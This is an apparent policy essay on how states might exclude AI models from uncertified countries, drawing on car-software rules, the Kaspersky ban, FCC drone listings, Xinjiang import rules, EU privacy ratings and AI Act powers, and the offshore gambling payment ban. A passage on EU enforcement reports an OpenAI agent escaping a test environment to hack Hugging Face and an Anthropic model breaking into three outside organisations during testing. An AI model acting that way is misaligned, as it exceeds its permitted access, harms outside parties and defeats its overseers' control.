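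Software components designed, developed, manufactured or supplied before March 17, 2026 are also exempt, provided that no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them after that date. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained both exemptions in July 2026. But the bureau's later guidance narrows the second one. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, software that a foreign person supplies after the cut-off counts as covered software even if it was written earlier. A carmaker that wants to keep using old Chinese code therefore needs to have obtained its own copy before the cut-off, and needs a company outside foreign adversaries' control to maintain it.

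Under a cut-off date like this, a company that had already downloaded DeepSeek's weights could keep running them for years, but a company using the same model through DeepSeek's API would lose access, because DeepSeek supplies the service anew with each request.

### Kaspersky: stopping the updates

The Commerce Department had used the same executive order against a single company the year before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's June 2024 *Final Determination* on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, was the first of its kind. It barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with American customers from July 20. From September 29, the company could also no longer send updates to existing customers or run its security network on American computers. Holland & Knight (2024) noted that the ban also covers other companies' products that contain Kaspersky software, including those sold under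 another brand.

Users who kept the program would face no legal penalty but would bear the risk of doing so, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*. That risk grows quickly, because antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new attacks. In September 2024 Kaspersky transferred its American customers to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango, and some users complained that UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky's program on their computers without their permission.

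So the government ended the use of software people had already installed by giving orders to the seller, without searching anyone's computer. The same tactic would stop a remote AI model at once, but not downloaded weights, which run without updates. Downloaded weights gradually fall behind newer models, but a hospital using them to summarise notes may not care for some time.

### Drones and robots: where the factory is

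Equipment that transmits by radio, including drones, generally needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may sell it in the United States. The Commerce Department has no such power to approve products before sale. The FCC cannot authorise anything on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk.

On December 22, 2025, the FCC added every drone and critical drone component "produced in a foreign country" to its list of equipment that cannot receive new authorisations. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) explains that a group of government agencies had made the security judgement the day before, which left the FCC no discretion. A company applying for authorisation must certify that its product isn't on the list. The listing did not in itself withdraw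 existing authorisations, so models already approved could stay on sale.

This origin rule is much simpler than the one for cars, because the applicant only has to know where the factories are, not who owns them. It is also much cruder, since it treats a drone from Japan the same as one from China, while a drone from a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio would pass the origin test. The same entry on the list also covers equipment from makers that Congress named in a 2024 defence law, including the Chinese companies DJI and Autel. One purpose was to build up American industry, which helps explain why the government shut out allies too.

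The first exemptions came 16 days later. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) exempts drones and components on the Blue UAS list, which the Department of War approves after checking their supply chains and trying to hack into them. It also exempts products that meet the Buy American standard, which requires that they be made in the United States and that domestic components make up more than 65% of component costs. Both exemptions end on January 1, 2027, unless a newer determination replaces them.

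The government first excluded all foreign drones, but within weeks it was assessing individual products again. The same might happen with an AI scheme. If members excluded a whole country and then found that their own companies depended on one of its models, they would face pressure to test that model separately, much as Just Security proposes for all capable models.

In 2026 the FCC extended its approach to advanced robots made abroad. By October, the chipmaker Intel was asking for an exception, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Intel told the FCC that it needed specialised foreign machines to make chips, that no proven American alternatives existed and that replacing the machines would take years. Both Intel and the newspaper had an interest in making the ban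 look harmful. Still, the petition is an example of an origin rule hindering another industry that the United States wants to keep at home.

### Xinjiang: the importer must prove it

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reverses the burden of proof. Since June 2022, American customs officers have had to refuse entry to any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, on the presumption that forced labour went into them. The importer can rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody used forced labour, which is a demanding standard in American law. Importers have almost always tried instead to show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. For a cotton shirt, this requires documents tracing the cotton from the field through the spinning mill to the sewing factory.

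According to its published figures, Customs and Border Protection had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth nearly $3.7 billion, by the summer of 2025. It turned thousands of them away and released thousands of others after reviewing the importers' documents. The releases may mean that officers stopped many lawful shipments, or that some importers' documents made their supply chains look cleaner than they were.

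Most of the stopped goods, by value, had not come directly from China. Malaysia and Vietnam each accounted for more than China did, largely because of electronics such as solar panels, which can contain silicon from Xinjiang. This is some evidence that banned materials travel through third countries, but stopped shipments are only suspected of containing them, and factories in South-East Asia have ordinary commercial reasons to buy Chinese materials. There is more direct evidence for cotton. Before the law took effect, *Laundering Cotton* (2021), by Laura Murphy and colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University, traced Xinjiang cotton through garment factories in several other Asian countries to Western brands.

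Customs can also test the cotton itself, because its isotopes reveal roughly where it grew. A provenance test could serve a similar purpose for AI models, if customs could obtain the weights.

### One hospital scanner under three rules

Suppose a German company ships a hospital scanner to an American port. The scanner's built-in computer runs an AI model that drafts the radiologist's report. The company made the model by fine-tuning DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own servers in Germany and has not published it. Germany is certified, but China, where DeepSeek is based, is not.

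Under a declaration like the carmakers', the American importer would have to certify that nobody under Chinese jurisdiction had designed or developed the model. It could not truthfully do so, because DeepSeek developed the original weights. The open-source exemption would not help, because the German company kept its version private. The exemption for older software would not help either if it used the car rule's cut-off of March 17, 2026, because DeepSeek released V4 in April. If the company had built on DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, it might have qualified by showing that it had downloaded the file before the cut-off. The importer would need an authorisation, or a scanner that used a different model.

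The evidence in this case is easy to get because the German company knows which model it fine-tuned. If it had bought the finished model from a supplier that called the origin a trade secret, the importer would have to rely on the supplier's word. The car rule's arrangement for confidential documents would then be useful, because the supplier could disclose the origin to the regulator without telling its customer.

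A place-of-production rule would instead require the importer to prove where the scanner was built. Under the drone version, a scanner built in Germany would fail even if it ran an American model. If the company moved assembly to Ohio and bought enough American parts, the scanner could pass with the Chinese-derived model still in it, because the 65% test measures cost and weights that are free to download would add almost nothing to the foreign share.

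To close that gap, the state would have to list the model as a critical component and decide where a model is "produced". That could mean the developer's headquarters, the data centre that trained the original weights or the place of the last training run. Under the third definition, the scanner's model would be German. The state could enforce whichever definition it chose through the Food and Drug Administration, whose approval new medical devices of this kind already need before sale.

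A presumption like the one for Xinjiang would put the heaviest burden on the importer. Customs would hold the scanner until the importer proved by clear and convincing evidence that the scanner's model was not descended from an uncertified one. This importer would fail, but a competitor that had trained its own model from scratch would also have to prove its case, using training records that most developers have never shown to a customer. Even then, it might be unable to rule out that some of the text it collected from the web came from a Chinese chatbot. The scheme would need to set a limit on how much such text was acceptable.

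Importers could also have a second way to overcome the presumption, as they do under the shrimp ban. An importer could concede that a model came from China but show that its developer met the common standard. This would answer the Appellate Body's objection to punishing careful producers for their government's failings, but someone would have to inspect developers such as DeepSeek.

Customs officers would also need a reason to stop the scanner. They can single out cotton shirts and solar panels because those products often contain Xinjiang materials and are easy to recognise, but a scanner running a Chinese-derived model looks like any other scanner. The state would need the importer to declare the model before the scanner was shipped, or else it would have to presume that every device containing AI was banned, which would hold up many harmless ones.

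## The European Union: rating foreign privacy law, and taking AI models off the market

The European Union already rates other countries' privacy laws. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may send Europeans' personal data freely to countries whose privacy protection the European Commission has approved, but need extra safeguards to send it anywhere else. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand that a developer take a general-purpose AI model off the European market. These two powers are not connected, but together they come close to what Trager and colleagues propose.

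### How a country earns a privacy rating

Article 45 of the GDPR lets the Commission issue an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets this as protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, though a country may provide it by different means. The United States similarly had to accept different means of protecting turtles after losing at the WTO.

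Besides the country's privacy statute, the Commission considers how easily police and intelligence agencies can obtain data, whether foreigners can get a remedy if those agencies misuse it, and whether the country has an independent and effective privacy regulator. The EU's national privacy regulators then give an opinion, and the member states vote. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

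By the end of 2025, fewer than twenty countries and territories had an adequacy decision, among them Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A decision can cover only some of a country's organisations. Canada's applies to commercial organisations, and the American one applies only to companies that have signed up to a set of privacy principles.

Some governments have changed their rules to qualify. South Korea's talks with the Commission stalled over the independence of its privacy regulator, so South Korea strengthened the regulator by law in 2020 and won approval the following year. This is close to what the AI proposal is meant to achieve. Japan instead added stricter rules that protect only data transferred from the EU. A country seeking an AI certificate might likewise closely supervise only the models its companies export, which would do nothing about a dangerous model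 kept for domestic use.

### The United States loses its rating twice

The Commission first approved data transfers to the United States in 2000, under an arrangement called Safe Harbour. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to Ireland's privacy regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the agency could read it. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of Safe Harbour, on which more than 4,000 companies relied. It held that the Commission had never properly established that American law protected the data. It also found that American security agencies could override Safe Harbour's privacy principles.

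The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, nine months later. The Court struck that down too, in July 2020, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent body to hear their complaints about it. Both times, the Commission had rated one of the EU's most important trading partners too generously, and it took a lawsuit that began with one private citizen to correct the mistake. The board of an international AI organisation would be under similar pressure to pass a powerful member, so an independent court would need to review its ratings too.

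Data kept flowing after both judgments because companies could use standard contracts instead. The Commission writes these contracts, in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data to roughly European standards. They were already the usual method; in a 2019 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 88% of companies that sent data out of the EU said they used them.

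A contract binds the company that signs it but not that company's government. The Court therefore ruled in 2020 that a company sending data abroad must check whether the other country's law lets the recipient keep its promises. If it does not, the sender must add protection, such as encryption that the recipient cannot undo, or stop sending the data. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transfers to the United States under standard contracts and gave it about five months to stop them. The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision for the United States that July, before the deadline, and Meta continued the transfers.

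By then the American government had made some changes. In October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a review court to hear foreigners' complaints. Negotiations had begun soon after the 2020 judgment, which removed the rating and cast doubt on the contracts. Meta told investors in early 2022 that without a legal way to transfer data it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. The effects of the two pressures are hard to separate, but losing the rating alone would mostly have meant more paperwork for companies, while losing the contracts as well threatened their business.

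The reform is also fragile, because a later president can revoke the order. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees some of the surveillance. The EU's General Court upheld the third decision that September, but it considered only the situation in 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The French politician who brought the case appealed.

An AI scheme could similarly admit models from uncertified countries if outside auditors had inspected the developers. This might work better than privacy contracts, because audits can make up for a weak regulator, while no contract can stop a government from spying. But a developer that could enter the market through an audit would have less reason to press its own government for better regulation. If members want certification to push other governments to regulate better, they would have to make the audit route expensive,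 narrow or temporary.

### When a model enters the European market

Under the AI Act, officials assess AI products and their providers, wherever the providers are based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

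These duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes models supplied free of charge. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give APIs, downloads, cloud services and apps as examples of ways to place a model on the market. The definition covers DeepSeek V4, which is supplied in several of these ways, and avoids the gap that a ban on importing "goods" would leave.

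A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Under Article 54 of the Act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks the provider's documents, keeps them for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, but not necessarily any assets it could seize.

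Developers of free, open models do not need a representative and can skip most of the documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To estimate that number, researchers usually multiply the parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For V3, the model it released in December 2024, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

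6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it, but unless it does, a developer could release an open model as large as V3 in Europe without appointing a representative there.

Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but not V4.

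Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains someone else's model further also becomes the provider of the modified model if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Light fine-tuning, like that of the German company with the hospital scanner, would almost certainly fall below that threshold, so an origin rule with the same threshold would still count the company's model as Chinese. Such a rule would be easy to state, but regulators would need to know how much computing power each developer had used. It would also miss distillation, which does not reuse the original weights.

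Meta dealt with the rules through its licence. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, on terms that gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use the versions that could interpret images. They could still use finished products containing those versions. Under the Commission's later guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company takes on the provider's duties. The EU can then enforce the rules against it even when the original developer is out of reach, provided the company admits which model it used.

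### How the Commission can remove a model

The Act lets general-purpose models enter the market without the prior approval that foreign airlines need, and the AI Office usually steps in afterwards. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider complies when documents are not enough to show this. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

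If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93*, in the same edition, allows it to "request" that the provider comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can easily withdraw a remote service by no longer serving European customers. It is much harder to see how it could recall downloaded weights. The Act defines a recall only for finished AI systems, as getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled. DeepSeek cannot do any of this to a file on a company's own server. It could delete its official copy, but a European company that had already downloaded V4 could keep running it without breaching Article 93, which is directed at providers.

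The Commission has stronger tools against chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a provider builds on its own model, and gives it the same general powers over them as a national product safety authority. A 2019 regulation lets these authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to have DeepSeek's chatbot site blocked, even though it must rely on DeepSeek to withdraw the model.

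*Article 23*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require a European company that imports a high-risk AI system to check that the maker has completed the required safety assessment, written the technical documents, added the CE mark and appointed a representative. The importer will not be allowed to sell a system if it has good reason to think the system breaks the rules. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

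Unlike American carmakers, who must declare where their software came from, European importers will not have to declare where the model inside a product came from. The Act defines an importer as someone who brings in an AI system, so nobody counts as the importer of a model on its own.

### What the Commission has done so far

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the power to request information. In August it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

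OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention after two incidents they disclosed in July. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model library, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

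On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may limit the investigations because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, though Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment. Either way, the dispute supports one argument for rating countries. A law about products on the market is hard to apply to a model that does harm while still in the laboratory, but a good national regulator could supervise the laboratory.

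The AI Office is also small. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before it gained its new powers. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission still prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

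### Why a foreign company might comply

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and few large technology companies want to give them up. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies apply European rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. In her account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator willing and able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot move elsewhere, and companies that find it hard to keep their European business separate.

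AI may not meet that last condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites Christoph (2026), who argues that many companies had to rebuild their data systems for the GDPR, so a weaker version for other markets saved them nothing. An AI provider, however, can sell the same model everywhere and write the additional risk assessments only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025), whom the paper also cites, argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be expensive for companies that sign the code.

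Iradukunda's point is strongest for safety training and security, which a developer usually does once per model. It is weaker for filters around a hosted model, because the provider can switch those on for one region. Companies could apply even privacy rules region by region more easily than Christoph's argument suggests. In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its consumers worldwide, but Facebook changed its terms so that some 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the new law.

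For a market ban, whether companies obey European rules in Europe matters more than whether they apply them elsewhere. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused in 2025, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Signing is also weak evidence of how well a company complies. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms.

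Other companies have delayed AI products in Europe because of EU rules. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until the spring of 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Both companies eventually launched, which suggests that the market was worth the trouble.

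A company with nothing to lose in Europe can ignore the regulators instead. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet, including many of Europeans, to build a facial recognition system for police. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators fined it about €100 million in total under the GDPR. Clearview has no office in the EU, and after the Dutch regulator announced a €30.5 million fine in September 2024, its chief legal officer said the fine was unenforceable. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator in 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

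A foreign provider can comply with EU rules, leave the market, or keep operating there without complying. A big market makes complying more attractive than leaving because the provider would lose more revenue if it left. But complying is better than ignoring the rules only if the EU can collect a fine or interrupt the provider's sales, and that depends on assets, paying customers or a chokepoint in Europe. A developer that gives away its model weights may have none of these.

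Trade pressure can also make the EU reluctant to use its powers. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* discusses criticism from Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who considers enforcement against the leading AI developers politically fragile. A formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would be an early test of that claim.

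### Rating countries under the AI Act

Only a few of the AI Act's rules depend on a provider's country. Foreign providers need a representative, for example, and Article 39 lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU assess high-risk systems. Otherwise, a developer from a country with no AI regulator can sell in Europe on the same terms as one from a country with an excellent regulator.

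To turn the Act into a certification scheme, the EU would need a provision like the GDPR's Article 45 that authorised the Commission or an international body to rate foreign AI regulators. It would then have to ban models from countries that failed. It would also need a rule for deciding which country a model came from, because the Act's definition of a provider identifies only the company responsible for the model. If the ban was to cover DeepSeek, the EU would have to change the exemption for open models. The Commission would also need powers over hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses that run downloaded weights, since many of them would keep offering or using a banned model after its developer had withdrawn it.

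Parliament and the member states would have to pass all this as new legislation. They can move quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and they signed it the following July. But that law mostly postponed and simplified duties, while a ban on AI from particular countries would impose new ones and invite retaliation.

The hardest decision would be how to rate the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, and European businesses would lose access to them if both countries failed. When the Court of Justice struck down the American privacy ratings, companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, so the EU did not face a similar choice. Without an equivalent for AI, the Commission would have a strong reason to pass the United States, however well or badly it regulated AI.

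## Offshore gambling in the United States: blocking payments, and what trade law allows

A foreign company with no assets in a country can ignore that country's fines, as Clearview did in Europe, but it usually still wants money from customers there. American banks began refusing payments to foreign gambling websites in about 2000, and a federal law has backed these refusals since 2006. Few countries have tried for so long to shut out a purely digital foreign service. The gambling ban also led to a WTO ruling that is probably the closest precedent for a ban on foreign AI services.

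### Why the United States went after the money

About 1,800 gambling sites operated from outside the United States in 2002, according to *Internet Gambling* (2002), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. About half of the industry's customers were American (Ramasastry, *The New Federal Law Banning Payments for Online Gambling*, 2006). American prosecutors could charge the operators under the Wire Act of 1961, which forbids businesses to take bets by wire across state or national borders, but first had to catch them. In one successful case, Jay Cohen, who helped run a betting site from Antigua, was arrested in 1998 and sentenced to 21 months in prison (Platzer, *Remote Gambling*, 2012).

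Banks were easier to reach. When a gambler enters a card number, the site sends a request through its own bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. From about 1998, Visa and MasterCard required gambling sites to attach two codes to each request, one identifying a gambling business and the other an online sale. An American bank could then refuse the payment automatically, wherever the site was.

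At first, no law required banks to block these payments. GAO interviewed eight large card issuers, which together handled more than 80% of purchases on American Visa and MasterCard cards, and all eight had started blocking gambling payments by June 2002. One reason was that some gamblers had refused to pay their card bills, arguing that the bank had helped them place an illegal bet. Banks have no such motive to block subscription payments to a foreign chatbot, so an AI ban would probably have to compel them from the start.

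Some online casinos estimated that banks were refusing four out of five card requests. The sites responded by using false codes, or by paying another merchant to put the charges through its terminal. They also turned to intermediaries such as PayPal, because a bank could see that its customer was paying PayPal but not what the money was for. Two-thirds of the gambling sites in GAO's 2002 survey advertised PayPal, and some sites offered bonuses to customers who used an intermediary. PayPal soon stopped handling gambling payments.

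### What the 2006 law made banks do

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which President Bush signed in October 2006, made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for an illegal online bet. It also required regulators to write rules making banks and other payment companies block such payments. The Act relied on existing federal and state laws to define which bets were illegal, and did not ban any new type of gambling.

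The Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury issued the rules two years later, in *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008). They cover cards, cheques, wire transfers, money transmitters and the automated system that moves money between bank accounts in batches. Only card payments carry a code that shows what the payment is for. For the other systems, the rules mainly rely on banks to investigate business customers when they open an account. A gambling site can get past that check with a front company that claims to sell something else.

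About 35 of the roughly 40 people and organisations that commented on an official list of illegal gambling businesses wanted one. The regulators refused because they would have had to interpret gambling laws that other authorities write and enforce, and because gambling sites could easily change the names under which they took payments. The machines that clear cheques also do not read the payee's name, so they could not have checked it against a list.

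An AI scheme would avoid part of this problem, because the international body would publish which countries had failed. But banks would still need to know which merchants sold AI from those countries, and the merchants could change their names too.

Gambling codes also don't show whether a bet is legal. Platzer reports that after the rules took effect in June 2010, several card issuers blocked payments to companies that take bets on horse races, even though most states allow people to place these bets remotely. To avoid similar mistakes with AI, banks would need to know where a merchant's model came from as well as what the merchant sold.

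### Poker before and after the prosecutions

The new law quickly drove out publicly traded gambling companies, many of them listed in London. *Risky business* (Laffey, 2008) describes how much those companies had risked on American customers. The consulting firm H2 Gambling Capital estimated that American betting on foreign sites fell from $6 billion in 2006 to $4 billion in 2007.

Other companies stayed, including Absolute Poker, which announced three days after the Act became law that Congress had "no control over" its payment transactions. Fiedler and Wilcke (2012), in *The Market for Online Poker*, tracked 4.6 million player identities between September 2009 and March 2010. They estimated that the United States still had the world's largest online poker market in 2010, with 1.43 million active players and $973 million in revenue, or 27% of the world total. They collected these data before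 the payment rules took effect, though many banks had already been blocking card payments for years.

On April 15, 2011, federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, and several people who had handled their payments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), the companies had disguised deposits as purchases of jewellery and golf balls from hundreds of fake online shops. When banks kept detecting this, the companies and their payment processors allegedly looked for small banks in financial trouble and offered to invest in them. One processor and an associate agreed to put $10 million into SunFirst Bank in Utah, whose vice chairman also received a $20,000 "bonus". In 2012 another processor, Ryan Lang, admitted deceiving banks into handling hundreds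 of millions of dollars in gambling payments (U.S. Department of Justice, 2012).

Eight of the eleven defendants were outside the United States, so arrests alone would not have stopped the games. The government also froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries and seized five internet domain names. Within days, PokerStars and Full Tilt signed agreements with the U.S. Department of Justice that barred American deposits, let them keep serving players elsewhere and required an independent monitor. The following year they settled the government's civil claims for $731 million. The prosecutions succeeded against these companies because they were large and had money that governments could freeze.

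They did not end offshore gambling. About 300 offshore operators still served Americans in 2011, according to an estimate for the casino industry. In Batt (2021), the gambling lawyer Behnam Dayanim says the 2006 Act did not even "substantially diminish" illegal online gambling. He may be too harsh, given the fall in 2007, but later estimates support him over the longer run.

The latest estimates differ widely. *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says* (Pempus, 2026) cites an estimate, commissioned by a group that campaigns against gambling harms, that Americans lost $97.4 billion on unregulated gambling sites in 2025, more than three times what they lost on legal ones. The American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, puts illegal online casino revenue at $18.6 billion a year, in an article published by IMGL, an association of gambling lawyers. It puts losses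 to offshore sportsbooks and illegal bookmakers at another $5 billion. *‘Completely Made Up Numbers’* notes that offshore sportsbooks share no data and that the legal industry uses such estimates for lobbying. Even the casinos' total is several times the 2006 figure, though the methods differ and prices have risen.

Payment blocking may have become less effective as gamblers found other ways to pay. GAO expected blocked sites to move to electronic cash, and many now take cryptocurrency, which a customer can send without a bank. Most customers still have to buy the cryptocurrency with money from a bank, but the bank sees a payment to an exchange rather than to a gambling site. Enforcement has also been weak. In August 2025, 50 attorneys general asked the Justice Department to act against offshore gambling, according to NAAG's *Coalition of Attorneys General Urges DOJ Crackdown on Offshore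 Gambling* (2025). Pempus writes that no federal crackdown like the one in 2011 has followed.

### Antigua's complaint

Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country that had licensed many of the sites, complained to the WTO in 2003. Its case, known as US–Gambling, concerned the Wire Act and two other federal laws, because the payment law did not exist yet.

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each country lists the types of services in which it promises foreign suppliers access to its market. The United States had listed recreational services "except sporting" and argued that this wording excluded gambling, but the Appellate Body decided in 2005 that gambling was included. A country that has made such a promise without reservations may not limit the number of suppliers. The Appellate Body treated a total ban on remote gambling as a limit of zero, and so found that the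 United States had broken its commitment.

The United States could still rely on an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The first panel had rejected this defence because the United States had not held talks with Antigua before imposing the ban. According to the WTO's published conclusions, the Appellate Body reversed that finding and accepted that the ban was necessary.

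The defence failed on another condition, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The first version of the shrimp ban had failed on the same condition. The US Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied to these companies as well as to foreign ones.

Antigua had also complained that the United States had not prosecuted three American betting companies. The panel counted this against the United States, but the Appellate Body did not. An AI scheme might therefore withstand a trade challenge despite a few lapses in enforcement against domestic developers, but a written exemption for a favoured company would be much harder to defend.

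The United States decided to remove gambling from its list of GATS commitments rather than open its market to Antigua's sites. GATS allows this if a country compensates its trading partners. The USTR, the American trade office, argued that the removal would make the dispute moot. Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, but in December 2007 an arbitrator set them at $21 million a year, largely because he assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races.

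Antigua could not hurt the United States much by taxing American goods, so the arbitrator let it seek permission to suspend American intellectual property rights up to the same value. Antigua could then, for example, have sold American films without paying their owners. It asked for permission in January 2013 but had not used it by mid-2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). Wohl, an analyst at the U.S. International Trade Commission, warned that such retaliation could be difficult and costly to manage. By September 2017 the United States owed about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to New's *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (2017). The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative still lists the dispute as pending in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

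### Would a ban on uncertified AI be necessary?

Trager and colleagues set out the necessity test in an appendix. A WTO panel weighs four things:

1. how important the interest is that the ban protects;
2. how much the ban contributes to protecting it;
3. how severely the ban restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They consider the importance of AI safety obvious and concede that the second and fourth points depend on how a state designs its ban. They expect that bans would pass, but this also assumes that the bans follow internationally agreed standards.

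A ban's contribution to its aim does not have to be large. The gambling ban passed even though Americans continued to gamble offshore, so an AI ban would not have to be fully effective either. But the importing state must explain how the ban reduces a danger, which would be hard to do for a washing machine that an uncertified chatbot helped design.

China could also argue that testing each model, as Just Security proposes, would be less restrictive than a ban. Such tests would come too late to prevent accidents during training, but a ban on imports cannot prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory either, unless it leads China to regulate its developers. The state would therefore have to defend its ban as a means of pressure, and would need some evidence that the pressure was likely to work.

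Trager and colleagues add that WTO rules on technical barriers favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could write, but those rules apply only to goods. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body decided that an organisation does not count as an international standard-setter if countries can join only by invitation. If a few major states founded the IAIO, they would have to let other countries join on equal terms for its standards to count.

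### Is AI a good or a service?

Trager and colleagues assume that trade law covers AI, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is debatable. A washing machine with an AI model inside is clearly a good, and answering requests through an API looks like a service, but WTO members have never agreed how to classify a downloaded file.

The classification matters because WTO rules prohibit most import bans on goods, whereas a country promises market access only for the services it has listed. The European Union and the United States listed data processing in the 1990s, when nobody was thinking of chatbots, so a panel would have to decide whether the term covers them. The gambling case suggests that never having intended to cover chatbots may not help the importing state, because the Appellate Body held the United States to an entry that the US government said was never meant to cover gambling.

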